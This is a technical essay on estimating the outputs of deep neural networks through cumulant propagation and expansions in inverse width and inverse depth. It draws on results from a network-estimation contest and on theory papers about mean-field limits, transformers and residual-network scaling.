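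In *Separate-Universe Response Closure for Deep ReLU Networks*, the participant Cipo measured how the squared error of cumulant propagation grows with depth in 30 networks of the Phase 1 size. Fitted between layers 8 and 32, the error grew as L^2.69 for K = 3 (95 percent interval 2.45 to 2.94) and as L^4.13 for K = 4 (3.94 to 4.36). These exponents are close to the conjectured values of 3 and 4, and since the conjecture is an upper bound, growth a little slower than L³ does not contradict it. All 30 networks had the same width, so the fit supports the dependence on depth but cannot show that L/n is the right combination.

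At layer 32, the third-order cumulant method had about 13 times the squared error of ordinary sampling, but it used 37 percent of the compute budget while sampling used all of it. The fourth-order method had about 6 times the squared error of sampling and would have needed roughly 100 times the budget. The extra order therefore still more than halved the error, but took over 200 times the compute. If the error trends of both cumulant methods continued, the fourth-order estimate would become worse than the third-order one at about 57 layers, where L/n is 0.22.

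Wu and colleagues had already seen extra orders make the estimate worse in narrower networks. A participant called amalgonim found a similar effect at the Phase 1 size, according to *A technique census of Phase 1*, another participant's survey of the public write-ups. Amalgonim used exact moments instead of propagated ones and added corrections for the last ReLU order by order. The error fell up to the fourth order and then rose, as in a divergent series. Because the moments were exact, the rise could not have come from errors in earlier layers.

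One team in the survey, hyojun_kwon, found that a layer passes on an error in the mean at almost its original size. These errors don't grow exponentially with depth, but they accumulate because each layer adds more. The team also found that the error of the third-order method grew 3.1-fold, 7.9-fold and 11.8-fold with successive doublings of depth. A power law would give the same factor each time, such as 8 for L³, so a single power law may not describe the whole range.

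With errors this large, corrections that need little compute could work about as well as tracking higher cumulants. Another write-up, *Characterizing a systematic scale bias in the Gaussian-closure estimator*, multiplies a simple Gaussian estimate by one constant. This cut the squared error by a factor of about three at depth 32, and propagating third cumulants did no better.

Cipo's entry replaced the full set of fourth cumulants with an approximation built from at most four matrices per layer, using coefficients fitted on other networks. At layer 32, where the systematic expansion performed poorly, the approximation had about half the squared error of the full fourth-order method and used about half the budget. Ordinary sampling still had about a third of the approximation's error. Cipo points out that the approximation has no known small parameter and no bound on its error. Cipo's team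 also entered a second method, which combined analytic estimates with evenly spread inputs. *Phase 1 Write-Ups, Team Puffi* reports that its score was 18 times better.

The best evidence on whether L/n or √n sets the break-even depth comes from the survey's author, jamesrahenry (2026), whose August update in *A Technique Census of Phase 1* compared a simple analytic estimate with sampling at equal compute, for five widths and seven depths. Sampling caught up at about 24 layers for width 128, at 32 for width 256, between 32 and 48 for width 512, and at 48 or more for width 1,024. If break-even came at a constant L/n, 24 layers at width 128 would imply 96 layers at width 512. The √n rule implies 48, the upper end of the measured range. The grid is coarse, but the results fit the √n rule much better.

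### What changed in Phase 2

For Phase 2, AIcrowd made the networks four times wider and half as deep because it said it wanted to make methods like cumulant propagation more competitive. It still expected 16 layers to be a challenge for these methods.

The most detailed public account of a Phase 2 entry is *Everything we tried*, by 504aldo, a one-person team ranked about tenth at the time. 504aldo reported a public score of 5.4 × 10⁻⁹ for a method based on third cumulants and about 1.2 × 10⁻⁶ for pure sampling, which is more than 200 times worse. Even the organisers' second-order example scored 3.9 × 10⁻⁷, about three times better than sampling.

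The first third-order entry had a squared error 88 times smaller than that example's, before the adjustment for compute. If the constants c₂ and c₃ are similar, the conjecture predicts a factor of n/L, which is 64 here. The agreement is good for such a rough estimate, and suggests that at this size the expansion behaves as a controlled one should. The full third-order method would have used 3.7 times the compute budget, so 504aldo first had to find ways to do nearly the same calculation with less compute. A low-compute substitute for some of the fourth-order terms then halved the remaining error.

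The entry also shows that corrections from early layers still matter at the end of the network. Each ReLU layer creates new third cumulants, and later layers carry them forward. When 504aldo kept only those from the latest four or five layers, the squared error became at least six times larger. This rules out dropping old corrections to make the computation grow only in proportion to depth.

Comparing the two phases doesn't isolate the effect of L/n, because the width, depth, budget and rules all changed together. In Phase 1, contestants could run code outside the contest's operation counter, with the time it took counted against their budget, but Phase 2 prohibited this. Contestants in Phase 2 could also learn from the methods published after Phase 1. The change in budget probably mattered less. The budget and the number of weights both rose about eightfold, so the budget was enough for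 about 65,000 runs of the network in each phase.

AIcrowd planned to award the prizes based on a rerun of each team's chosen entry on new networks, not on the public scores. It also planned to publish a report on the results and announce the winners on 15 November 2026. In September, the leading public entries were more accurate than 504aldo's and used less computation, and 504aldo did not know how they worked.

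### From MLPs to transformers

Large transformers have small depth-to-width ratios. The table uses the published sizes of three models, with n the width of the residual stream.

| Model | Width n | Layers L | L/n | L⁴/n² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, largest version (2019) | 1,600 | 48 | 0.030 | 2.1 |
| GPT-3 (2020) | 12,288 | 96 | 0.008 | 0.6 |
| Llama 3.1 405B (2024) | 16,384 | 126 | 0.008 | 0.9 |

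For the two larger models, L/n is half that of the Phase 2 networks. But L⁴/n² is close to one, between its values in Phase 2, where cumulants outperformed sampling, and Phase 1, where they did worse. A random MLP of this size should therefore allow an accurate third-order estimate, but it is unclear whether sampling would reach the same accuracy with less compute. If we count attention and the MLP as separate layers, L/n doubles and L⁴/n² becomes 16 times larger, close to the Phase 1 value for both models.

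Neither ratio transfers directly to a transformer, even one with random weights. Each part of a transformer only adds to the residual stream, so the relative variance of the stream's squared length is of order 1/n at any depth, provided the additions are small enough that all L layers together contribute a fixed amount of variance. Most transformers also rescale the vector to a roughly fixed length before each part, which removes this fluctuation from that part's input. Both features should make depth less harmful than in a plain MLP.

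Attention has the opposite effect. A head in GPT-3 works with vectors of 128 numbers, so each attention score is a sum of 128 products, however wide the stream is. Dividing the depth by this smaller width gives 0.75 instead of 0.008. The head then exponentiates the scores, so an error of 0.5 in one score changes that token's weight relative to the others by a factor of 1.6. The head also applies the same matrices at every position, so errors can be correlated across tokens, and averaging over a long context may not remove them.

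Some theory exists for transformers with random weights. *Effective Theory of Transformers at Initialization* (Dinan, Yaida and Zhang, 2023) works out how signals and gradients pass through wide, deep transformers, and uses the results to choose initial weights and learning rates. *The Shaped Transformer* (Noci et al., 2023) takes width and depth to infinity together. In that limit the covariances between tokens' vectors remain random, and their distribution depends on L/n. So the ratio can still matter with attention and residual connections, although Noci and colleagues had to modify the attention weights to get a well-behaved limit. Both analyses describe the ensemble of random transformers, so neither bounds the error of a fixed-weight average.

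## What is left of the inverse-width expansion after training?

An expansion in inverse width can still hold after training, but it no longer starts from Gaussian activations, and its corrections grow with the amount of training data. The earlier bounds assume random weights, whose signs make most correlations between neurons cancel. Gradient descent instead keeps whatever correlations lower the loss. The Alignment Research Center expects that in a trained network, particular high-order deviations from a Gaussian can matter much more than the low-order ones its method tracks.

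### A trained second layer

ARC has studied one of the simplest networks where this happens. It has n₀ independent standard Gaussian inputs and one very wide hidden layer with random weights. A trained second layer combines the hidden neurons into a single number f, which passes through one more activation function to give the output. If the hidden layer is wide enough, the second layer can make f approximate almost any function of the inputs, so the higher cumulants of f need not be small.

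Suppose training has made f equal to the product of three inputs, x₁x₂x₃. Its mean is 0 and its variance is 1, but its fourth cumulant is 24 and its sixth is 3,000. The true average of ReLU(f) is 0.254, while the Gaussian approximation gives 0.399. Adding the fourth-cumulant term, g₄κ₄/24, brings the estimate to exactly zero, and adding the sixth-cumulant term takes it to 4.99. A wider hidden layer would not help, because these are the cumulants of the function the network is supposed to compute.

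ARC therefore does not expect cumulant propagation to work here. Instead, it expands f in Hermite polynomials of the inputs. The coefficients of degree d fill a table with n₀ᵈ entries, and each cumulant of f is an infinite sum of products of these tables. For x₁x₂x₃, only the degree-3 table is non-zero, so this description is short even though the cumulants are large.

ARC lets the estimator receive the tables as advice, a string of extra information that comes with the network, and believes that a program could learn them alongside gradient descent. The tables fit in the advice as long as sampling would need fewer runs than the hidden layer has neurons. The infinite sum is harder. Brute force works if the hidden layer is vastly wider than the input, but for one that is merely large, ARC was still looking in 2025 for an efficient way to find the terms that matter.

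### How the output scaling chooses the limit

When all the layers train, theorists usually begin with infinite width, and there is more than one way to get there. Consider a two-layer network

f(x) = s Σᵢ aᵢ g(wᵢ·x),

with n hidden neurons and random starting weights that make each aᵢ and each wᵢ·x about 1 in size. We are free to choose the constant s. At the start the terms have random signs, so the output is about s√n. Suppose that training then has to move the output by about 1, and that every neuron helps by shifting its own term aᵢg(wᵢ·x) by δ. The shifts add up to snδ, so δ has to be about 1/(sn).

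| Output scaling s | Output at the start | Shift δ per neuron | Values at n = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/√n | about 1 | 1/√n | output 1, shift 0.01 |
| 1/n | 1/√n | about 1 | output 0.01, shift 1 |

With s = 1/√n, each neuron has to move less as the network gets wider, which is the lazy regime. With s = 1/n, each neuron has to change substantially at any width, which is the feature-learning regime. *Dynamics of Finite Width Kernel and Prediction Fluctuations* (Bordelon and Pehlevan, 2023) covers both with s = 1/(γn), so each neuron shifts by about γ. Holding γ fixed as n grows gives feature learning, and shrinking it as 1/√n gives the lazy regime.

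The learning rate also has to change with width, or the output would move too little or too much at each step. For deep networks, the maximal-update parametrisation sets the initial weights and learning rate of each layer so that all the layers keep learning features as width grows. *Global Convergence and Rich Feature Learning in L-Layer Infinite-Width Neural Networks* (2025) tabulates a version in which the hidden weights start with the usual variance of 1/n and the output weights with a variance of 1/n².

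Most practical networks follow neither recipe exactly. *Global Convergence in Deep Networks via the Second Law of Thermodynamics* (2026) points out that the standard choice leads to the lazy regime at infinite width if the learning rate is small enough. Real networks with the standard choice still learn features, plausibly because they have finite width and larger learning rates than the infinite-width analysis allows.

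### The lazy regime: easy corrections, frozen features

If each of n neurons moves by 1/√n, the second-order effects of these moves on the output add up to only about 1/√n. The output is then nearly linear in the change of the weights, and one table of numbers, the neural tangent kernel, determines the course of training. For two inputs x and x′, the kernel is

Θ(x, x′) = Σ (∂f(x)/∂w) (∂f(x′)/∂w),

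summed over all weights w. It measures how much a training step on x′ changes the output on x. At infinite width the kernel is the same for every random start and stays fixed during training. With a squared loss and small steps, we can split the training error into the kernel's eigenvectors, and each part decays exponentially at a rate set by its eigenvalue.

*Finite-Width Neural Tangent Kernels from Feynman Diagrams* (Guillen, Misof and Gerken, 2026) computes corrections in 1/n to the average kernel. For networks with GELU activations, the first correction agreed with averages over 100,000 random networks at widths above about 20. For ReLU networks, the paper proves that the average of Θ(x, x) needs no correction at any width. All these comparisons use untrained networks. Following the kernel through training at order 1/n requires further tables built from higher derivatives.

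Features do not move in this limit. Dmitry and Lauren note that in the known lazy settings, networks only memorise modular addition. Lazy networks would also need exponentially many examples to learn some functions that ordinary training learns easily. Dmitry and Lauren think correction terms help only where the uncorrected theory already does well.

Roberts and Yaida, whose book expands in the ratio of depth to width, L/n, defended this approach in the comments on a post by jylin04. They argued that features change at the first order of their expansion, that successful networks tend to have L/n between 0.01 and 0.1, and that the error after the first order is about (L/n)². They also said that the maximal-update parametrisation is strongly coupled, so many of their tools do not apply to it. A commenter objected that the expansion works best where the network learns the fewest features. I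 think the objection is fair for large language models, whose usefulness depends on learned features, but it doesn't settle how much feature learning the first order can capture.

### The feature-learning limit is a self-consistent equation

With s = 1/n the output is an average over neurons. As n goes to infinity, it becomes an average over a probability distribution ρ of neurons:

f(x) = ∫ a g(w·x) ρ(a, w) da dw.

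The gradient for each neuron depends on the other neurons only through the network's errors, and so only through f. If we knew f at every moment of training, we could compute each neuron's path separately from its starting weights. Together, the paths give ρ, and the f computed from ρ must match the f we assumed. This self-consistency condition determines the solution, much as a similar condition determines the magnetisation in the mean-field theory of a magnet.

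Dmitry and Lauren tested this directly. They trained a wide two-layer network on a task with two-dimensional inputs, and its neurons' weights formed a clover-leaf pattern. They then trained 2,048 single neurons, each on its own, to respond to the trained network's outputs. These neurons formed the same clover leaf and, when combined, gave a similar loss. When the outputs came from a network closer to the lazy regime, the pattern did not match.

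Dynamical mean-field theory does the same for deeper networks. *Transfer Learning in Infinite Width Feature Learning Networks* (2025) explains that the training of a whole layer reduces to a random process for a single neuron, with statistics that depend on averages over the layer. *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* (2026) describes how to solve the equations by repeatedly sampling the single-neuron process and updating the averages.

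In this limit the neurons are independent once we know the averages, but the forward and backward passes are not independent of each other, because the network uses each weight matrix W to compute its output and the transpose Wᵀ to compute the gradients. After one training step, the activations contain a part proportional to Wᵀg, where g is a gradient. When the next forward pass multiplies this part by W, the result contains WWᵀg, which does not average out, so the correct equations include it. *Feature Learning Dynamics in Infinite-Depth Neural Networks* (2025) shows that replacing Wᵀ with an independent random matrix loses this term and causes an error that remains at infinite width if the depth is fixed.

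The infinite-width limit helps greatly with the estimation problem because every network trained in the same way computes the same function, so the fixed-weight average and the ensemble average agree. But the limit's equations take the training data and the learning rule as input, while a mechanistic estimate takes the trained weights. Solving the equations amounts to simulating the whole training run in another form.

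### Corrections at finite width

Bordelon and Pehlevan worked out the leading corrections to this limit. Let q stand for the network's predictions and the layer averages that govern its training. Over random starts, the probability of a given q is proportional to e^(nS(q)), where the function S does not depend on n. For large n, nearly all the probability lies close to the maximum of S, which is the mean-field solution. The average squared deviation from this solution is Σ/n plus terms of order 1/n², where the curvature of S at its maximum determines the covariance Σ. The expansion allows the features to move substantially during training, so it is a counterpart for trained networks of the expansion for random ones. Bordelon and Pehlevan's derivation meets the standards of physics but does not rigorously bound the remaining terms.

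They first tested it on an easy case, 1,000 two-layer networks of width 256 that learned a single example. The squared deviations fell as 1/n, as predicted. The variance of the training error rose and then fell as the networks fitted the example. Stronger feature learning reduced the variance of the networks' predictions on a new input, which suggests that such networks are closer to their infinite-width limit than lazy ones are.

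The expansion becomes less accurate as the number of training examples grows. For m unrelated examples in a two-layer linear network, the correction to the average training error is still of order 1/n, but the variance contributes m/n, because each example adds a direction in which the random initialization leaves an error. The leading correction is no longer accurate once m is comparable to n. So at least in this model, the small parameter after training is m/n, the ratio of examples to neurons. If each training step uses new data, the input dimension replaces m.

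Bordelon and Pehlevan saw signs of the same problem in six-layer networks trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs. Narrow networks learned more slowly than wide ones, even after averaging over eight random starts. Training speed changed linearly with 1/n in wide networks, but a second-order term became visible at widths of about 100 and below. A smaller training set kept the speed closer to the linear prediction.

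The next order is infeasible to compute for most deep networks, because even the leading covariance requires a table whose size grows as the fourth power of the product of training steps and examples. With 100 steps and 100 examples, the table has 10¹⁶ entries.

### Wide transformers have more than one limit

A transformer's width is the number of attention heads times the dimension of each head, and the two can grow separately. Bordelon, Chaudhry and Pehlevan (2024), in *Infinite Limits of Multi-head Transformer Dynamics*, found that taking the number of heads to infinity leads to a different limit than taking the head dimension to infinity.

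As the dimension per head goes to infinity, ordinary gradient descent stays stable only if the attention scores are divided by this dimension instead of its usual square root. All heads in a layer then follow identical paths during training and act as a single head. In image transformers trained for 2,500 steps, the variance across heads fell as the inverse square of the dimension, as predicted, but it did not fall with the usual square root. This limit therefore poorly describes a network that needs heads with different jobs.

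If the number of heads goes to infinity while the dimension of each head stays fixed, the heads stay different. Each becomes an independent draw from a distribution that training shapes, and only averages over heads become predictable. GPT-3 has 96 heads per layer, so one over the number of heads is about 0.01. In small image transformers, the squared distance from the limit fell in proportion to one over the number of heads early in training, but more slowly later. Bordelon and colleagues could not compute the limit, so they used the average output of their widest networks instead.

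Their exact analysis assumes plain gradient descent, a fixed number of steps and a fixed amount of data. Language-model training uses variants of the Adam optimiser, which rescales each weight's step, and larger models usually train on more data. *Uniform Scaling Limits in AdamW-Trained Transformers* (2026) proves convergence for one of these variants, AdamW, as the depth and the number of heads grow, with a bound that does not depend on the number of tokens. However, its transformers let each token attend to later ones, unlike language models that generate text.

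### Modular addition

The most complete description of a trained network in this style is for addition modulo a prime p, where the network receives a and b and must output the remainder of a + b after division by p. In *Grokking as a First Order Phase Transition in Two Layer Networks*, Rubin, Seroussi and Ringel (2023) predict the distribution of the weights that a network learns for this task and the point at which useful features appear.

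Each hidden neuron has one weight wₐ for each possible a and one weight v_b for each possible b, and it outputs (wₐ + v_b)². If both sets of weights are cosine waves of the same frequency k, the square contains the product

2 cos(2πka/p) cos(2πkb/p) = cos(2πk(a + b)/p) + cos(2πk(a − b)/p).

The first term depends only on a + b, which is what the network needs. The output layer can combine such terms from many neurons to pick out the right answer.

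Training uses a squared loss, weight decay and added random noise of strength σ², and it runs until the weights reach a steady distribution. All p² pairs are in the training data. In the wide limit, the neurons are independent given the network's average error. The symmetries of the task force this error to stay proportional to the target, so one number r, the fraction not yet learned, describes it completely. For a neuron that gives power Φ to frequency k in both sets of weights, the negative log probability is, up to a constant factor,

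p (Φ − u r² Φ² + c Φ³),

where u grows as the noise falls and c comes from an extra weight-decay term. The linear term favours small weights. The quadratic term rewards a neuron for carrying the same frequency in both inputs, and the reward is larger while the error is large. As neurons take up frequencies, r falls and the reward shrinks, which closes the self-consistent loop.

When the noise is strong, the only important minimum is at Φ = 0, and the weights fluctuate around zero like Gaussian noise. A second minimum becomes equally deep when ur² = 2√c. For p = 401 and n = 1,000, with the other constants that Rubin and colleagues use, this condition gives σ² ≈ 0.236, close to the 0.227 from their full numerical solution. Below that point, some neurons carry a frequency while others still fluctuate around zero. By σ² ≈ 0.175, nearly all neurons carry a frequency, and r has fallen from 1 to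 0.7.

The large factor p keeps the weights close to one of these minima, and their distribution becomes exactly a mixture of Gaussians as p goes to infinity. The theory predicts both the centres of the mixture and the share of neurons near each. Cumulant propagation starts from a single Gaussian, so it would have to recover this structure from its corrections.

Dmitry and Lauren describe the account as verified to extremely high precision. In the main text of their paper, Rubin and colleagues test the method on a task other than modular addition, learning a function with a linear and a cubic part. They trained 200 networks for each setting, and the predictions agreed better with the trained networks as the networks were scaled up. The networks began to learn the cubic part from 3,000 examples, whereas lazy theory predicts they would need about 500,000. For modular addition, Rubin and colleagues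 compare the predicted cosine weights with earlier experiments by Andrey Gromov.

The setting is also very convenient. The network has two layers and a quadratic activation function, and no pairs are held out to test generalisation. Rubin and colleagues chose the extra weight decay so that the frequencies would separate, although a more natural choice gave similar results in an approximate calculation. They describe a steady state of noisy training, which ordinary training may never reach. Within these limits, I think theirs is the best controlled description of learned features we have.

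### Width against the amount of data

The main objection to all of these limits is that real networks are not wide compared with their training data. Dmitry and Lauren concede that rigorous results place a network in the lazy or the feature-learning regime only when its width is enormous relative to the data, and that no real model is that wide. Llama 3.1 405B has a width of 16,384 and was trained on about 15 trillion tokens, or nearly a billion tokens per unit of width. The estimate m/n is too pessimistic for text because tokens are strongly related to one another, but no one has shown that this structure makes up for a factor of nearly a billion.

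They reply that it makes no sense to ask which regime a whole model is in, because a particular mechanism may need little data and behave as it would at infinite width even if the network around it does not. Modular addition supports this. The theory of Rubin and colleagues becomes exact in a limit where the width grows as p⁴ and the number of examples as p², where p is the modulus, so the width must grow as the square of the data. Yet the cosine solution also appears far from this limit. Neel Nanda and colleagues found that a one-layer transformer uses Fourier waves and trigonometric identities to add modulo 113, as *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) recounts. In two-layer networks, *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) traces how training aligns the phases of these waves until the neurons' combined output favors the right answer.

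This is good evidence that an infinite-width theory can predict the right mechanism. It is weaker evidence that the theory can bound a network's error, since two networks can use the same trigonometric identity and still make different errors. Harder tasks also lead to harder equations, so *Mitigating the Curse of Detail* (2025) gives up exact prediction and uses heuristic arguments to predict only how the number of examples needed grows with problem size.

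### How fast language models approach the limit

Vyas, Atanasov and colleagues (2023), in *Feature-Learning Networks Are Consistent Across Widths At Realistic Scales*, trained networks of many widths with the maximal-update parametrisation and measured the width at which their behaviour stopped changing. For one pass through CIFAR-5m, a set of five million small images, a width of 128 was nearly enough. ImageNet, a harder image task, needed about 512. Transformers making one pass through Wikitext-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles with about 100 million words, needed about 4,000. Beyond these widths, the networks' predictions on individual test inputs also agreed, and the transformers' attention patterns looked nearly identical.

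The agreement gets worse as training continues. On the harder tasks, networks of different widths followed the same loss curve at first, and then the narrower ones fell behind. Averaging the outputs of many narrow networks removed the effect of random initialization, but the average still did worse than one wide network. So finite width shifts the average output as well as making individual networks vary around it. Large language models train for far longer than one pass through Wikitext-103 and would probably need a width much larger than 4,000.

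In *Understanding the Mechanisms of Fast Hyperparameter Transfer*, Ghosh, Wu and Bietti (2025) trained four-layer Llama-style transformers on Wikitext-103 at widths n up to 2,048. The gap between the loss and its estimated infinite-width value shrank as n^(−0.52). At this rate, a network must be about 84 times wider to cut the gap by a factor of ten, whereas a 1/n correction would require only ten times the width. If the trend continued, the gap at a width of 16,384 would still be about a third of the gap at 2,048. The exponent is uncertain because the infinite-width value comes from a fit, but it is hard to reconcile with a loss whose leading correction is 1/n at these widths.

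Fits to narrow networks can also be misleading. In one experiment with a two-layer network, the best learning rate changed little up to a width of 8,192 and then shifted abruptly, so the old value was clearly a poor choice for wider networks.

As width grows, some parts of training converge much faster than the total loss. Ghosh and colleagues split each update of a weight matrix into directions and ranked them by their effect on the loss. In the transformers they studied, the top 60 directions produced most of the improvement, and their contribution was almost the same at every width. Nearly all the benefit of extra width came from the remaining directions, especially late in training. This fits the idea that only some mechanisms follow the infinite-width limit. In a similar analysis of two-layer image networks, the part that was stable across widths corresponded to easy examples, and the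 part that depended on width corresponded to hard examples in the tail of the data.

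## Is inverse depth a small parameter in residual networks?

Inverse depth is a small parameter for residual networks whose layers are scaled correctly at initialization, with error bounds that hold for a fixed number of training steps. Trained language models match this theory only in part. Most of their layers make fairly small changes to the residual stream, but the changes from neighbouring layers point in nearly unrelated directions. The layers therefore look more like many noisy versions of a similar computation than like steps along a smooth path.

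### Two ways to add up small updates

Suppose that each of L layers multiplies its output by L^(−α) before adding it to the stream:

xₗ₊₁ = xₗ + L^(−α) fₗ(xₗ).

The α that keeps the size of the summed updates fixed as L grows depends on how closely the updates align. If they all point the same way, their sum is about L × L^(−α), so α must be 1. If they point in independent random directions, they largely cancel and their sum is about √L × L^(−α), so α must be 1/2.

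With α = 1 and functions fₗ that change gradually from layer to layer, the residual update is Euler's method, the simplest way to solve a differential equation numerically. The network approximates dx/ds = f(x, s) from s = 0 to s = 1 with step size 1/L. With α = 1/2 and random functions, the limit as L grows is a stochastic differential equation, in which random noise continuously perturbs the residual stream.

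A one-dimensional example shows how fast each version converges. If f(x) = x in every layer and α = 1, the network multiplies its input by

(1 + 1/L)ᴸ = e (1 − 1/(2L) + 11/(24L²) − …),

and the limit is e. For the random version, let layer l multiply the stream by 1 + wₗ/√L, where the wₗ are independent standard Gaussians. The logarithm of the total factor is

Σ wₗ/√L − Σ wₗ²/(2L) + …

Here Σ wₗ/√L is a Gaussian number B with variance 1, and Σ wₗ²/(2L) is close to 1/2, so the limit multiplies the input by e^(B − 1/2). But Σ wₗ²/(2L) fluctuates by about 1/√(2L), which determines the error for any one network.

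| L | α = 1: error | α = 1: error after the first correction | α = 1/2: typical error for one network | α = 1/2: error in the mean square over networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4.6% | 0.4% | 21% | 4.6% |
| 100 | 0.50% | 0.005% | 7.0% | 0.50% |
| 1,000 | 0.05% | 0.00005% | 2.2% | 0.05% |

With α = 1/2, the ensemble average converges as 1/L, but a single network converges only as 1/√L.

Trained layers can combine both behaviours. Suppose layer l of an L-layer network multiplies the stream by 1 + wₗ/L, where the wₗ have mean m and standard deviation σ. As L grows, the total factor approaches eᵐ. At finite L, its logarithm differs from m by two errors. The sampling error is about σ/√L and arises because the average of the wₗ over L layers is only roughly m. The step error is (m² + σ²)/(2L). In a deep enough network, the sampling error is larger.

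### Width and depth together

Chizat (2025), in *The Hidden Width of Deep ResNets*, found the same two errors in trained nonlinear networks. His layers contain M units each and have branches scaled by 1/(LM). After a fixed number of training steps, the network differs from its infinite-depth limit by at most a constant times

1/L + 1/√(LM).

As a residual network gets deeper, it approaches the limit that theorists had previously reached by making every layer infinitely wide, even if it has only one unit per layer. In a small experiment with 100 training steps, 0.15/L + 0.22/√(LM) fitted the error relative to this limit well, where L is the depth and M is the number of units per layer.

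These constants depend on the width n of the residual stream. Chaintron, Chizat and Maass (2026), in *ResNets of All Shapes and Sizes*, let n grow too and obtained an error of order

1/L + √(n/(LM)) + 1/√n.

For Llama 3.1 405B, whose MLPs are three to four times as wide as its residual stream, the terms are about 0.008, 0.05 and 0.008, with the sampling term again the largest. However, the bound multiplies all three by constants that grow faster than exponentially with the number of training steps and examples, so it guarantees nothing for a real training run. The proof also leaves out normalisation and extends to attention only formally, for heads of fixed size. Even with the best choice of shape, the bound falls only as the number of parameters to the power −1/6, so reducing it tenfold takes a million times as many parameters.

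For branches scaled by 1/√L, Zhang and Hayou (2026), in *Width and Depth Limits Commute During Training in Linear Residual Networks*, proved that the width and depth limits commute. This means that the trained network approaches the same output whether width or depth goes to infinity first, or both grow together in any ratio. Fully connected networks behave differently, since their limit depends on L/n. In Zhang and Hayou's residual networks the two errors simply add, and after any fixed number of training steps the total is at most a constant times

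n^(−1/2) + L^(−1/2).

They then measured the two rates on a synthetic regression task, holding either width or depth at 12,288 and varying the other. The error fell roughly as n^(−1/2) with width n and, after the first few training steps, roughly as L^(−1) with depth L. The depth rate is faster than the proof guarantees, plausibly because the output averages over n neurons, which cancels much of the random error that slows convergence in a one-dimensional network.

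The proof needs gradient clipping, a common safeguard that caps the size of each training step. Without clipping, a typical network still converges, but rare starting weights produce very large outputs after one step, so at any fixed width the mean squared output grows without limit as depth increases.

The result covers only networks without nonlinear functions. Zhang and Hayou saw the same convergence with five common activation functions over ten training steps, but did not prove it for them. The result also leaves out attention and normalisation, and assumes that the number of training steps stays fixed as the network grows. Like the infinite-width limits, the theory describes a whole training run instead of starting from the final weights.

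### Why some scalings leave layers nearly linear

The choice of α also affects what a layer can learn. Take a layer with two weights, which adds L^(−α)W₂W₁x to the stream x. Training pushes all the layers towards the same goal, so to change the output by about 1, each layer has to move the stream by about 1/L. Each weight then has to change by about L^(α−1). The product W₂W₁ changes by

W₂ΔW₁ + ΔW₂W₁ + ΔW₂ΔW₁,

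and the last term is smaller than the others by a factor of L^(α−1). For α = 1 this factor is 1 at any depth. For α = 1/2 it is 1/√L, or 10 percent at 100 layers, so each layer becomes nearly linear in the change of its weights. This is the lazy regime again, now inside each layer. As with width, the scaling that makes training easier to approximate also restricts feature learning.

Dey, Zhang and colleagues (2025) made this argument for α = 1 in *Don't be lazy*. They combined α = 1 with matching rules for the learning rate and other settings, and called the result CompleteP. In their transformers, the best learning rate stayed nearly the same from 2 to 128 layers with α = 1 but shifted with α = 1/2. Compared with a recipe that adjusts only for width, CompleteP used 12 percent less training compute for the best-shaped model with 1.9 billion parameters, and 34 percent less for a 179-layer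 model of similar size.

Later papers disagree about whether α = 1/2 works. *Completed Hyperparameter Transfer across Modules, Width, Depth, Batch & Duration* (Mlodozeniec, Ablin and colleagues, 2025) corrected some of the rules and found that the best learning rate carried over across depth with both values of α. Its largest model did slightly better with 1/2. *Spectral Condition for μP under Width-Depth Scaling* (2026) used a different optimiser, Muon, but again found that only the CompleteP-style rule worked. At realistic depths, then, the extra linearity may do little harm, and the details of the optimiser may matter more.

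Looped transformers, which pass through the same layers several times, need both scalings. *Loop-μP* (2026) multiplies each branch by 1/(N√L) for N loops through L distinct layers. The factor 1/N is needed because repeated passes through the same weights add up coherently, and 1/√L is enough for the distinct layers because their weights start out independent.

### How large the updates are in trained models

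Most language models have no explicit factor of L^(−α), but normalisation has a similar effect. Each part of a layer receives an input vector of fixed length, so before training all the parts produce outputs of about equal length. After l parts, the residual stream has grown to about √l times that length, so the next part changes it by a fraction of about 1/√l. Training can alter this pattern.

Liu, Kangaslahti and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar*, measured how far each layer turns the stream in Pythia, a family of open language models. In the 24-layer model, a typical middle layer turned it by about 0.45 radians, or 26 degrees. An update at right angles to the stream must be about half as long as the stream to turn it that far, so the update is not very small. But across models of different depths, the average angle in the middle layers shrank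 roughly as 1/L, where L is the number of layers. The first and last layers turned the stream by nearly 90 degrees regardless of the model's depth.

Update size also varies along the network. Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025) found in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* that relative updates in the 80-layer Llama 3.1 70B were fairly steady through the first half, dropped sharply around the middle and grew again in the last few layers. They also trained linear maps between the layers of a shallow and a deep Qwen model. Each layer matched best with the layer at the same relative depth, as we would expect if the deeper model does the same work in smaller steps.

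Much of the similarity between neighbouring layers, which researchers often cite as evidence for small steps, comes from adding each update to the existing stream. If a stream is the sum of 50 perpendicular updates of equal length, adding a 51st gives a cosine similarity of √(50/51), or about 0.99, between the old stream and the new. *The Residual Stream's Effective Depth* (Gahtan, Galil and Bronstein, 2026) corrects for this with a measure that runs from 1, when all layers hold equivalent states, to L, when their states are unrelated. Perpendicular updates give a value just below 2 at any depth. Fifteen of sixteen language models scored 20 to 44 percent below that reference, mostly because their updates are correlated.

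Experiments that remove or reorder layers test the effect of an update directly. If two neighbouring layers multiply the stream by 1 + A/L and 1 + B/L, where A and B are matrices, skipping one changes the result by about 1/L, while swapping them changes it by (AB − BA)/L². Csordás and colleagues recount earlier experiments in which skipping or swapping layers did little harm, except at the first and last layers. In one experiment, removing half the layers barely lowered scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, but hurt performance in mathematics. Removing half the steps of a flow is a large change, so the MMLU result suggests that the test did not require those layers.

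A small update can still matter a lot. In *On the Geometric Structure of Layer Updates in Deep Language Models*, Yoo (2026) approximated each layer's update with a simple function applied to each token separately. The approximation captured most of the update's direction, but the size of the small remainder correlated strongly with how much the approximation changed the model's output. *Post-LayerNorm Is Back* (2026) found that removing a later layer from a standard transformer did more damage than removing an earlier one, except that the first layer did not follow this pattern.

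### A smooth path or an average of near-copies?

Small updates are consistent with either a smooth flow or an average over near-copies. In a smooth flow, each layer moves the stream slightly further along a path. In an average over near-copies, many layers approximate the same transformation with different errors, which partly cancel when the layers' updates are added. Liu and colleagues worked out how the two differ, assuming that errors in different layers are independent and that the loss grows with the square of the error near its minimum.

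| | Smooth flow | Average over near-copies |
|---|---|---|
| Directions of neighbouring updates | nearly parallel | nearly perpendicular |
| Error from one layer | 1/L² | 1/L |
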